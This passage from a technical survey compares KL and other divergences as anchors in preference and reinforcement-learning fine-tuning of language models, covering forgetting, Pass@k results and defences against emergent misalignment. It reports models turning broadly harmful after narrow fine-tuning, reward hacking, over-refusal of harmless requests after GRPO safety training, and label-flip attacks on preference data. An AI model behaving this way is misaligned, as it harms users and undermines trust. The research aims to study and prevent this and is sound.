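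Random flips are also a fairly mild kind of error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that if flips are independent of the responses' features and those features follow a normal distribution, DPO still learns the right direction of preference, so robust methods can improve only the scale and calibration. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models flips whose probability depends on the particular pair. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Before training, it computes how much each flip could matter and drops the pairs with the largest possible effect, which also removes some good data.

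Distributionally robust methods use a divergence to define the set of data distributions that training must guard against. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for the worst dataset within a given KL or Wasserstein distance of the observed one, where Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does the same for each pair's preference probability, within a χ² distance. In *TPO* (2026), guarding against flipped labels adds a penalty that stops the margin from growing without limit. With a KL set over whole datasets, the worst case gives extra weight to the pairs with the highest loss, which often include flipped pairs. This kind of robustness can therefore work against the kind that Hölder-DPO provides.

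### The anchor under Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO keeps DPO's anchor, since its margin still consists of log-ratios to the reference, as under a reverse-KL penalty. Its success therefore supports a redescending response to implausible labels, but is not evidence for the same response to large drift. The method may still reduce drift indirectly, because the policy no longer has to move far to fit mistaken labels.

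The fit term and the anchor can also vary independently within one loss. Kim and colleagues combined their new fit term with two f-DPO anchors. The win rate rose from 52% to 55% with Jensen–Shannon and from 34.5% to 39.5% with forward KL. At the shared β, forward KL with the new fit term was still well below ordinary DPO's 48.5%.

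## Experiments in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer by comparing a number with the known solution, running a database query or passing a proof to a proof checker. It then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Such a reward is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the anchor mainly serves to prevent forgetting.

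Most of the experiments use GRPO or a variant of it. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

Researchers track forgetting with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate

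Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Pass@k can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, so that Pass@1 is 10% and Pass@16 is 81%. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, Pass@1 rises to 50% and Pass@16 falls to 50%.

No choice of divergence makes a drop in Pass@k optimal on the training prompts. The policy can always match the reference and incur no penalty, so the optimal policy for each prompt is at least as likely as the reference to answer correctly. A drop must therefore come from imperfect training, from a model too limited to reach the optimum, or from test problems that the training prompts did not cover.

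### Rehearsing mastered prompts

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute falling Pass@k to the usual reverse-KL anchor and propose DPH-RL. Before training, the reference model generates eight answers to each training prompt. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct, or at least seven for the Qwen models. The reference model then generates one more answer to each mastered prompt, and the prompt still counts as mastered only if that answer is also correct.

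Training applies the reward only to unmastered prompts and the anchor only to mastered ones. The anchor therefore works like a retain loss in unlearning. It uses the reference's stored answers instead of new ones from the policy.

The forward-KL version, DPH-F, adds −log u for each stored answer. The reference's probabilities are fixed, so this amounts to supervised training on the reference's correct answers. Li and colleagues describe it as a kind of experience replay. The other version, DPH-JS, applies the Jensen–Shannon generator to the same ratio.

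Differentiating the forward KL loss, −log u, gives a pull of 1 on every stored answer, however rare the answer has become. The Jensen–Shannon pull is ½u log((1 + u)/(2u)), which is zero at u = 1, peaks at about 0.12 near u = 0.3 and falls to 0.02 at u = 0.01. This pull is redescending, so it acts only weakly on an answer that the policy has almost lost. Li and colleagues gave the Jensen–Shannon loss a weight of 0.2, against 0.01 for forward KL.

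In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird benchmark to write database queries in SQL, then tested it on Bird, a second SQL benchmark called Spider, and six sets of mathematics problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO without an anchor, and the reverse-KL run adds an anchor to DAPO's settings. The "one answer" columns give the model's accuracy when it always picks the most likely token. The mathematics column averages Pass@k scores with k between 8 and 64.

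| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, Pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no anchor | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no anchor | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

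Reverse KL and DPH-F scored nearly the same on Bird, the training task, but DPH-F lost much less than reverse KL on Spider and nothing on mathematics. Compared with DAPO, which has no anchor, reverse KL did better on both SQL benchmarks but worse on mathematics. Li and colleagues trained each method three times on SQL and kept the model with the best Pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are probably somewhat inflated for every method.

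DPH-F had a smaller advantage in the other experiments. With OmniSQL-32B, a larger model specialized in SQL, Pass@16 on Spider was 93.6 before training, 92.4 after GRPO and 93.3 after DPH-F. Training on mathematics instead lowered the Llama model's average Pass@k from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 54.4 with DPH-F. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under every method, from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL and to 70.4 with DPH-F.

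Li and colleagues also built a model that wrote SQL in five styles. After GRPO with reverse KL, most of its answers were in one style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix. Since all correct answers earn the same reward, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the ideal policy under either KL keeps the original mix of styles among correct answers, so the collapse to one style is a failure to reach the optimum.

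### How much the divergence explains

DPH-F differs from the reverse-KL run in more than the direction of the KL. It penalizes drift only on mastered prompts, removes the reward from those prompts, and measures drift on the reference's correct answers instead of the policy's own. Any of these changes could protect old abilities.

Li and colleagues' tests of α-divergences help to separate the effects because they keep DPH-F's split, stored answers and weight. In these tests, α = 0 is reverse KL and α = 1 is forward KL.

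| Training | Spider, one answer | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, ordinary method | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| α = 0.2, DPH method | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| α = 0.5, DPH method | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| α = 0.8, DPH method | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Forward KL, DPH method | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Moving to the DPH method with a divergence close to reverse KL raises the mathematics score by 9.4 points, and changing the divergence to forward KL adds another 3.1. About three quarters of the improvement therefore has little to do with the divergence. The other 3.1 points are uncertain, because about two thirds of them come from four extra problems solved on two small competition sets.

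Pass@16 on Spider shows the opposite pattern. DPH with α = 0.2 does no better than ordinary reverse KL, and the score rises steadily as α approaches forward KL. This fits the theory, since a higher α pulls harder on answers that have become rare. At u = 0.01, the pull on a stored answer is 0.08 for α = 0.2 and 0.49 for α = 0.8.

The last step to forward KL also changes the form of the loss. Adding a multiple of (u − 1) to a generator leaves the full divergence unchanged but changes a loss that covers only a few correct answers. The gradient of the α losses vanishes when u returns to 1, but DPH-F's −log u continues to raise the probability of the stored correct answers above its value under the reference.

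Other comparisons fix the divergence at Jensen–Shannon and vary other settings, which shift the results about as much as the whole range from α = 0.2 to forward KL does. Lowering the threshold for a mastered prompt from six correct answers out of eight to five raised Pass@16 on Spider from 84.1 to 88.9. Applying both the reward and the penalty to all prompts raised it to 90.3, but cut single-answer accuracy on Bird from 62.8 to 57.4, below GRPO. Adding the policy's own answers on unmastered prompts to the penalty raised the Spider score from 84.1 to 86.7. Lowering the weight from 0.2 to 0.01 reduced it to 80.8.

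Li and colleagues did not run exact reverse KL with the DPH split or forward KL with the ordinary method. Those two runs would much better separate the effect of the divergence from the effects of the rest of the design.

### Values and gradients

The estimator can also change which divergence the program actually minimizes, as the earlier comparison of K1 and K3 showed. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* analyses a third estimator, K2, as well. The table shows what each estimator does when the program adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Here u is the token's density ratio, and the averages are over the policy's choice of token.

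| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Weight on ∇log π | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log u | Reverse KL | 1 | Zero |
| K2 | ½(log u)² | Generally not a KL | log u | Reverse KL |
| K3 | 1/u − 1 + log u | Reverse KL | 1 − 1/u | Forward KL |

The weights for K2 and K3 are the marginal penalties of reverse and forward KL derived earlier. Of the two, only K3 gives the correct value of a token-level reverse KL, and only K2 gives the correct gradient. The training library verl offers a hybrid that combines K3's value with K2's gradient.

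This matters for DPH-RL because Li and colleagues say their reverse-KL baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation. If that means K3 in the loss, the baseline followed, on average, the gradient of a token-level forward KL. The experiment would then have compared two forward KLs, and the choice of prompts and samples would explain most of the difference between them.

A gradient that is correct on average can still fail to protect a forgotten answer. In the earlier example of a response that fell from 10% to one in a million, forward KL's average pull was 0.1. For a token whose probability fell by the same amount, K3 produces that average from a weight of about −100,000 in one sample in a million, and a typical training run never draws that sample. If the samples come from the reference, the token appears one time in ten with a pull of 1, which is often enough to affect training. Forward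 KL's strong protection against forgetting therefore depends in practice on sampling from the reference, as DPH-F does.

### A result in favour of reverse KL

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also proposes a method, FRPO, that adapts the sequence-level KL gradient described earlier to GRPO. It gives token t the weight

advantage − β · (sum of log u from token t to the end of the answer).

FRPO subtracts the penalty after GRPO has standardized the rewards, and this order matters. K1 in the reward was the unbiased choice in Shah and colleagues' analysis, but training collapsed at all three model sizes when the researchers subtracted it before standardizing.

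The paper's explanation is that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p for each prompt instead of the success rate p. The division also rescales any penalty inside the reward, so the anchor's strength varies from prompt to prompt. The effect is most extreme when every answer in a group is correct. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but when the KL penalty is inside the reward, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and standardizing scales those differences to unit variance however small β is.

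To compare the two directions, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 mathematics problems, using a K3-type penalty in FRPO. These are the Pass@16 scores:

| Test | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 75.6 |
| AIME24 | 32.2 | 22.3 |
| AIME25 | 11.8 | 18.9 |
| AMC23 | 79.2 | 70.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.6 | 53.1 |
| MinervaMath | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Average | 52.4 | 47.8 |

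Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL on five of the six tests. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the policy's answers more varied than is useful for mathematics. But the lead is fragile, because a correction to the K3 estimator lowered reverse KL's average score as much as switching to forward KL had. K3 is never negative, so its sum always pushes toward a penalty, and the researchers tried to correct this by subtracting an average. With the correction, reverse KL's average score fell to 47.9 and forward KL's to 46.4.

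The forward-KL runs may not have measured forward KL either. The paper's appendix defines the forward estimators for samples from the reference, but its algorithm samples from the policy. The appendix's K1 estimator, averaged over policy samples, equals minus the reverse KL, so using it as a penalty would reward drift. Its K3 estimator, averaged the same way, equals χ² minus the reverse KL. The main text gives a different K3 formula that is correct for policy samples, but the paper does not make clear which formula the experiments used. It reports that the gap between K1 and K3 was especially large for forward KL.

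The conflict with DPH-RL is therefore weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tested forward KL on stored reference answers to mastered prompts, while FRPO applied its version to the policy's own answers on every prompt. FRPO's results also cover only mathematics, the skill it trained, whereas DPH-F's clearest gains were on tasks outside its training data.

### Divergences that pull toward correct answers

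Three further studies report better results from a different divergence but change the fit term. Kruszewski and colleagues aim for the filtered model, the reference with its wrong answers removed. Their scale runs the opposite way from Li and colleagues', so α = 0 is forward KL. Training rewards each answer with

(p/π)^(1−α) − 1,

where p is the answer's probability under the filtered model. A wrong answer has p = 0 and always gets −1. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy gives 16 times too rarely gets 7, and one that it gives 16 times too often gets −0.88. At α = 0.999, every correct answer gets almost exactly 0, so training distinguishes right from wrong but hardly notices which correct answers are missing.

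The experiment used proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover trained on about 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 held out for testing. With α = 0.25, the model had the best Pass@256 of all the methods and also beat the starting model on a single attempt. With α = 0.999, it behaved much like GRPO, with high single-attempt accuracy and lower Pass@256. Between these values, raising α increased accuracy but reduced coverage.

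Very large values of p/π make training unstable when α is 0.5 or less, so the researchers capped the reward at 10 in those runs. At α = 0.25, the cap applies to any correct answer that is more than about 24 times too rare. Like Huber's estimator in robust statistics, the cap limits the influence of an extreme observation without discarding it.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a matching term to GRPO and keeps its reverse-KL anchor. For each group of answers, the term penalizes the squared difference between the policy's shares and target shares proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. The paper presents this penalty as an approximation to forward KL, chosen because squared differences keep the gradient bounded. Up to a constant factor, the penalty is the density power divergence with its tuning parameter set to 1.

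The main tests were combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, with many valid solutions of differing quality. The quality score rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on problems given as text, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. Performance on mathematics problems improved by 2.0%.

However, to avoid favouring short answers, this method computes the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so they differ from the policy's actual probabilities. For example, if two 1,000-token answers have averages of −0.30 and −0.31, the policy gives the first about 22,000 times as often as the second, but the method assigns them shares of 50.2% and 49.8%. The shares can therefore appear to match their targets even when the policy almost never gives one of the answers. The gains show that the extra term helped, but they provide little evidence about forward KL and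 none about the anchor.

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) use the divergence to separate answers with above-average rewards from those with below-average rewards. For every divergence they try, the reference enters through the log-ratio β log u, as in DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets each. They then ranked GRPO, six divergences and the untrained model on five mathematics tests.

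Jensen–Shannon had the best average rank across the six combinations of model and dataset, 3.0 against 4.9 for GRPO. It was not the best in every combination, and the differences in accuracy were small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on LIMR, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the six divergences scored between 61.2% and 61.9%. These scores are Pass@1, so they do not show whether any divergence preserved rarer solutions.

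Their theory may explain why the choice made so little difference. With unlimited samples and a fully flexible model, each of their divergences, used with its recommended settings, leads to a policy that gives only above-average answers. When the reward is right-or-wrong, that policy is again the filtered model.

Haldar and colleagues also tried safety training, using a learned reward model because no program can check the answers. The smaller model trained with GRPO began refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the combined safety and usefulness score was 38 with GRPO and between 37 and 55 with the six divergences. Adding human preference data to training raised the range to between 53 and 66. The extra data reduced reward hacking more than most changes of divergence did.

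### Training without an anchor

Many developers leave the anchor out when a program checks the answers. DAPO has none, and Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default in their GRPO runs because the reward is verifiable. Leaving the anchor out also avoids running the reference model during training. This is reasonable if reward hacking is the only concern, but even a perfect checker does not prevent forgetting.

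On the Lean problems, GRPO without an anchor did much better than the starting model at one attempt, but the starting model caught up by 16 attempts. For one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. In 256 attempts, it also failed to solve many problems that the starting model had occasionally solved. With an ordinary KL anchor at β = 0.1, the trained model failed on only three such problems, although fewer problems became easy. The stronger KL anchor thus prevented most of the loss, but α = 0.25 did even better on Pass@256.

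The FRPO experiments show that an anchor can also hinder learning. The table gives Pass@16 averaged over the six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The ordinary anchor is a KL penalty in the loss.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO, no anchor | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary anchor | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
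| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

Training with the ordinary anchor scored higher than training without one on all six tests at 4 billion parameters, but lower on all six at 30 billion. At 30 billion, FRPO scored eight points higher than the unanchored run, so how the penalty entered training mattered more than whether there was one. The paper's error estimates come from resampling the answers rather than repeating the training, so chance differences between runs may explain part of this pattern.

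Even without an anchor, Pass@16 rose at every model size. These models started with low scores on the skill that training targeted, and they gained more than they forgot. The Llama model in the SQL experiments had much more to lose because it started with a Pass@16 of 93.2 on Spider. After unanchored training, it scored between 76.7 and 80.6, and its mathematics score fell by about eight points. Developers who test only the skill they are training would miss the drop in mathematics.

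Raising the weight of the usual reverse-KL anchor can limit learning. In the SQL experiments, a model trained with a weight above 0.02 learned no better than DAPO, so Li and colleagues used 0.01. Penalizing drift only on mastered prompts avoids much of this problem, because the anchor no longer restrains the policy on prompts it has yet to master.

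## Forgetting and loss of safety after fine-tuning

In the SQL experiments, forgetting was worst on tasks outside the training data. Developers cannot test everything a model could do before fine-tuning, so it would help if drift on the new task, which is easy to measure, predicted how much the model forgets on other tasks. If one divergence predicted forgetting much better than the others, that would also be a reason to try it as the anchor.

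### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for such a predictor. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no anchor. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated benchmarks.

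The researchers needed many complete training runs to compare possible explanations, so they built a small problem. A network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task and clothing recognition together. It then trained on the digits alone, and the researchers measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on clothing. Some supervised runs used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer. The researchers collected about 500 models per method and fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

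| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

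The order of the first three rows fits the earlier theory, in which forward KL reacts most strongly to dropped responses. Suppose the original network is shown a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 20%. One trained network gives 0 a probability of 96% and the other four even digits 1% each. A second gives 0 a probability of 99.96% and the others 0.01% each. Forward KL rises from 2.1 for the first trained network to 5.8 for the second, while reverse KL rises only from 1.4 to 1.6 and total variation from 0.76 to 0.80.

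This is still a weak argument for a forward-KL anchor. Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, and the comparison comes from one toy problem. Fitting a quadratic curve also puts any measure that levels off at a disadvantage, even if it ranks the models in the same order. And a divergence that predicts forgetting after training may not be the best one to penalize during training.

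Shenfeld and colleagues also ran two tests that went beyond correlation. In the first, they worked out the distribution of always-correct labels closest to the original model's output. This is the filtered model described earlier, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Supervised training on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

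They also prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. Lambert discusses this result as implicit regularization, since drift stays small without any penalty. Neural networks do not generally meet the theorem's conditions, and the theorem concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the best predictor in the experiments.

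### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but in their experiments drift predicted forgetting less well. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured the average drop in accuracy across the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. One supervised method used correct answers from the original model, and another used those from a larger model. The table gives the drop in percentage points for the two smallest models, with the forward KL on the new task in brackets. A negative drop is an improvement.

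| Model and task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
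| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only 27% of the variation. GRPO has the smallest drop and by far the smallest KL in each row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL is an even poorer guide to forgetting when we compare different tasks. The Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and no forgetting, while the Qwen model trained on MMLU had a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks.

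Answer length may explain some of this. Values in the hundreds are presumably sums over whole responses, so longer answers would give a larger KL for the same change per token. The best fit in *RL's Razor* comes from many runs on a single task with one-word answers. KL is probably more useful for comparing similar runs on one task than as a general measure of damage.

### Learning from the policy's own answers

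Supervised training, which minimizes a forward KL, preserved less of what the model already knew than reinforcement learning with a KL anchor, which minimizes a reverse KL. The textbook rule implies the opposite, because the forward KL is mass-covering.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which one peak of a distribution stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. They trained the policy until it had gained 0.9 of the possible overlap with the new peak. When the policy was a single normal distribution, its overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, consistent with the textbook rule. They then gave the policy two peaks, the first near the old knowledge and the second free to move toward the new task. Forward KL stretched the second peak and took probability from the first, which reduced overlap with the old knowledge by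 0.12. Reverse KL moved the second peak into place and left the first largely intact.

The source of the samples matters as much as the direction of the KL. The forward-KL samples came only from the new peak, just as a fine-tuning dataset contains only the new task. Forward KL covers the distribution its samples come from, so it gave the model no incentive to preserve the old peak. The reverse-KL samples came from the policy, which still covered the old peak. But in further simulations, reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

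Experiments on language models support the emphasis on samples. Removing GRPO's KL anchor, with its weight of 0.05, hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, also forgot little, although they learned less. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the current model generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data.

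Supervised training on the original model's correct answers caused severe forgetting in the language models. This result is harder to explain, because with unlimited samples the training would lead to the filtered model, which caused the least forgetting in the digit experiment. One likely reason for the severe forgetting is that the training set held at most five answers per prompt, so the model could overfit to those answers. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also lowered accuracy on the new task.

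Developers can also limit drift in supervised training without new samples or a KL penalty. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in one update. The paper reports that this method performs about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the target task and better preserves general abilities.

### Emergent misalignment

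Fine-tuning can damage safety as well as ability. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how Betley and co-authors discovered it in 2025. A model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

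Emergent misalignment may partly be forgetting, with new training overwriting earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and find that misalignment usually increases as the model fits the narrow data more closely. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by making a model unlearn its refusals in a single domain. Even training on sound code can do slight harm. Kaczér and colleagues found that it raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.1% to 1.3%, while insecure code raised it to 4.0%.

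### Penalizing drift from the safe model

Kaczér and colleagues looked for a defence that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. To the ordinary training loss they added λ times the KL divergence between the current model and the original, computed on the same harmful examples. They compared this anchor with several alternatives:

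- LDIFS, a feature-space penalty, charges for the squared distance between the two models' internal activations.
- Persona vectors add a direction associated with "evil" behaviour to the activations during training, so that the weights do not have to learn it. The developers remove the addition afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and leaves out this instruction later.
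- Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless instruction data into the training set, here an extra 5%. A refined version, Interleaving++, picks the examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

A language model judged the answers. The first three columns below are averages over the four datasets, in percent. "Broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" is the share in the domain of the training data. The researchers count a high narrow score as a success, since a defence should not stop customers from teaching the model unusual behaviour. The last two columns give accuracy on harmless tasks. One is the three harder levels of OpSwap, an algebra test in which symbols such as + and × change meanings, and the other is question answering in Faroese.

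| Method | Broad | Incoherent | Narrow | OpSwap | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
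| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed 92% of the broad misalignment and produced the fewest incoherent answers, but it also cut narrow learning almost in half and prevented the model from learning the changed symbols. Interleaving++ removed 95% of the broad misalignment and left narrow learning intact. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between them are not reliable.

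With a 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with Interleaving++ at its default of 5% added data. Raising the added data to 50% reduced the Interleaving++ rate to 0.3%. Inoculation prompting worked much better at this size, with a rate of 4.5%, and persona vectors had the lowest rate of the methods at their default settings, 0.6%.

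Changing the weight of the KL penalty on the 7-billion-parameter model shows how far it can separate the two kinds of misalignment:

| λ | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

At λ = 0.03, the penalty removes about 40% of the broad misalignment and hardly affects narrow learning. No value of λ in the table removes nearly all of the broad misalignment while keeping most of the narrow learning. The small differences from the previous table at λ = 0.1 come from a second set of figures for the legal dataset.

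The complete failure on OpSwap is worse than we would expect at the optimum of the penalized loss. Suppose the data always require a token to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million. With λ = 0.1, the policy that minimizes this loss gives the token a probability of 69% if the penalty is a reverse KL and 91% if it is a forward KL. The paper's formula does not specify the direction, but a model at either optimum should solve some of the problems. The near-zero score suggests that training stopped far from the optimum, or that the program averaged over tokens in a way that made the penalty stronger than λ implies.

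Faroese was also unfamiliar to the model, yet the penalty slightly improved the result. The answers in that test are passages copied from a text, so the reference model may not have assigned the correct words an especially low probability. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how much the penalty would hinder realistic tasks.

They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without an anchor, to 88% with β = 0.1 and to 78% with β = 0.3, but fell to 61% with β = 1.0. Persona vectors did much more harm here, leaving accuracy at 38% at the strength used in the main experiments. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not reduce accuracy.

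### When the penalty ends

Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and co-authors (2026) that, after training with a KL penalty, a small amount of further training without it is enough for misalignment to spread again. This is unsurprising given Soligo and co-authors' explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one domain, and the result is more stable.

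An anchor changes which policy is best only while it is part of the objective. Once developers remove it, training on the harmful data moves the model toward the same broad solution as before. Replacing KL with another divergence would not change this, so a company that relies on an anchor has to keep it in every later training stage that uses harmful data.

However, the speed of the relapse may depend on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately. Differences in response length explained most of this effect, and after the researchers evened out the lengths, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Any claim about how easily misalignment appears or disappears needs a similar check.

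### Comparisons of divergences in safety training

None of these safety experiments tests a different divergence as the anchor, and a search of recent preprints found no safety study that does. The closest studies vary the fit term instead, and their rankings differ.

In self-distillation for safety, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. It receives extra instructions or information that make it answer more safely, and the student learns to match it without that help. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the student with an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. In *EOPSA* (2026), forward KL gave better safety and reasoning than reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon.

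*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite order when transferring safe behaviour from widely used languages to less common ones. On one test with Qwen-3-8B, attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time after training with reverse KL, 10.9% with Jensen–Shannon and 12.8% with forward KL. The order was the same on a second test and with a Llama model.

All three methods use a frozen copy of the original model, but the student is supposed to move away from it and become like the safer teacher. The results therefore provide little evidence about which divergence best limits drift from such a reference.

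One earlier paper does vary the anchor. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) trains models to estimate whether their answers are correct and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to keep their language close to the original model's. According to its appendix, neither direction of KL was sufficient for the best performance. This is some evidence for Jensen–Shannon as an anchor, but it doesn't show whether it preserves safety.

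### The prompts on which drift counts

Developers also choose the prompts on which to compute the penalty. Close to the reference, this choice can matter more than the divergence. If training changes the weights by a small vector w, the expected KL is approximately

½ wᵀFw,

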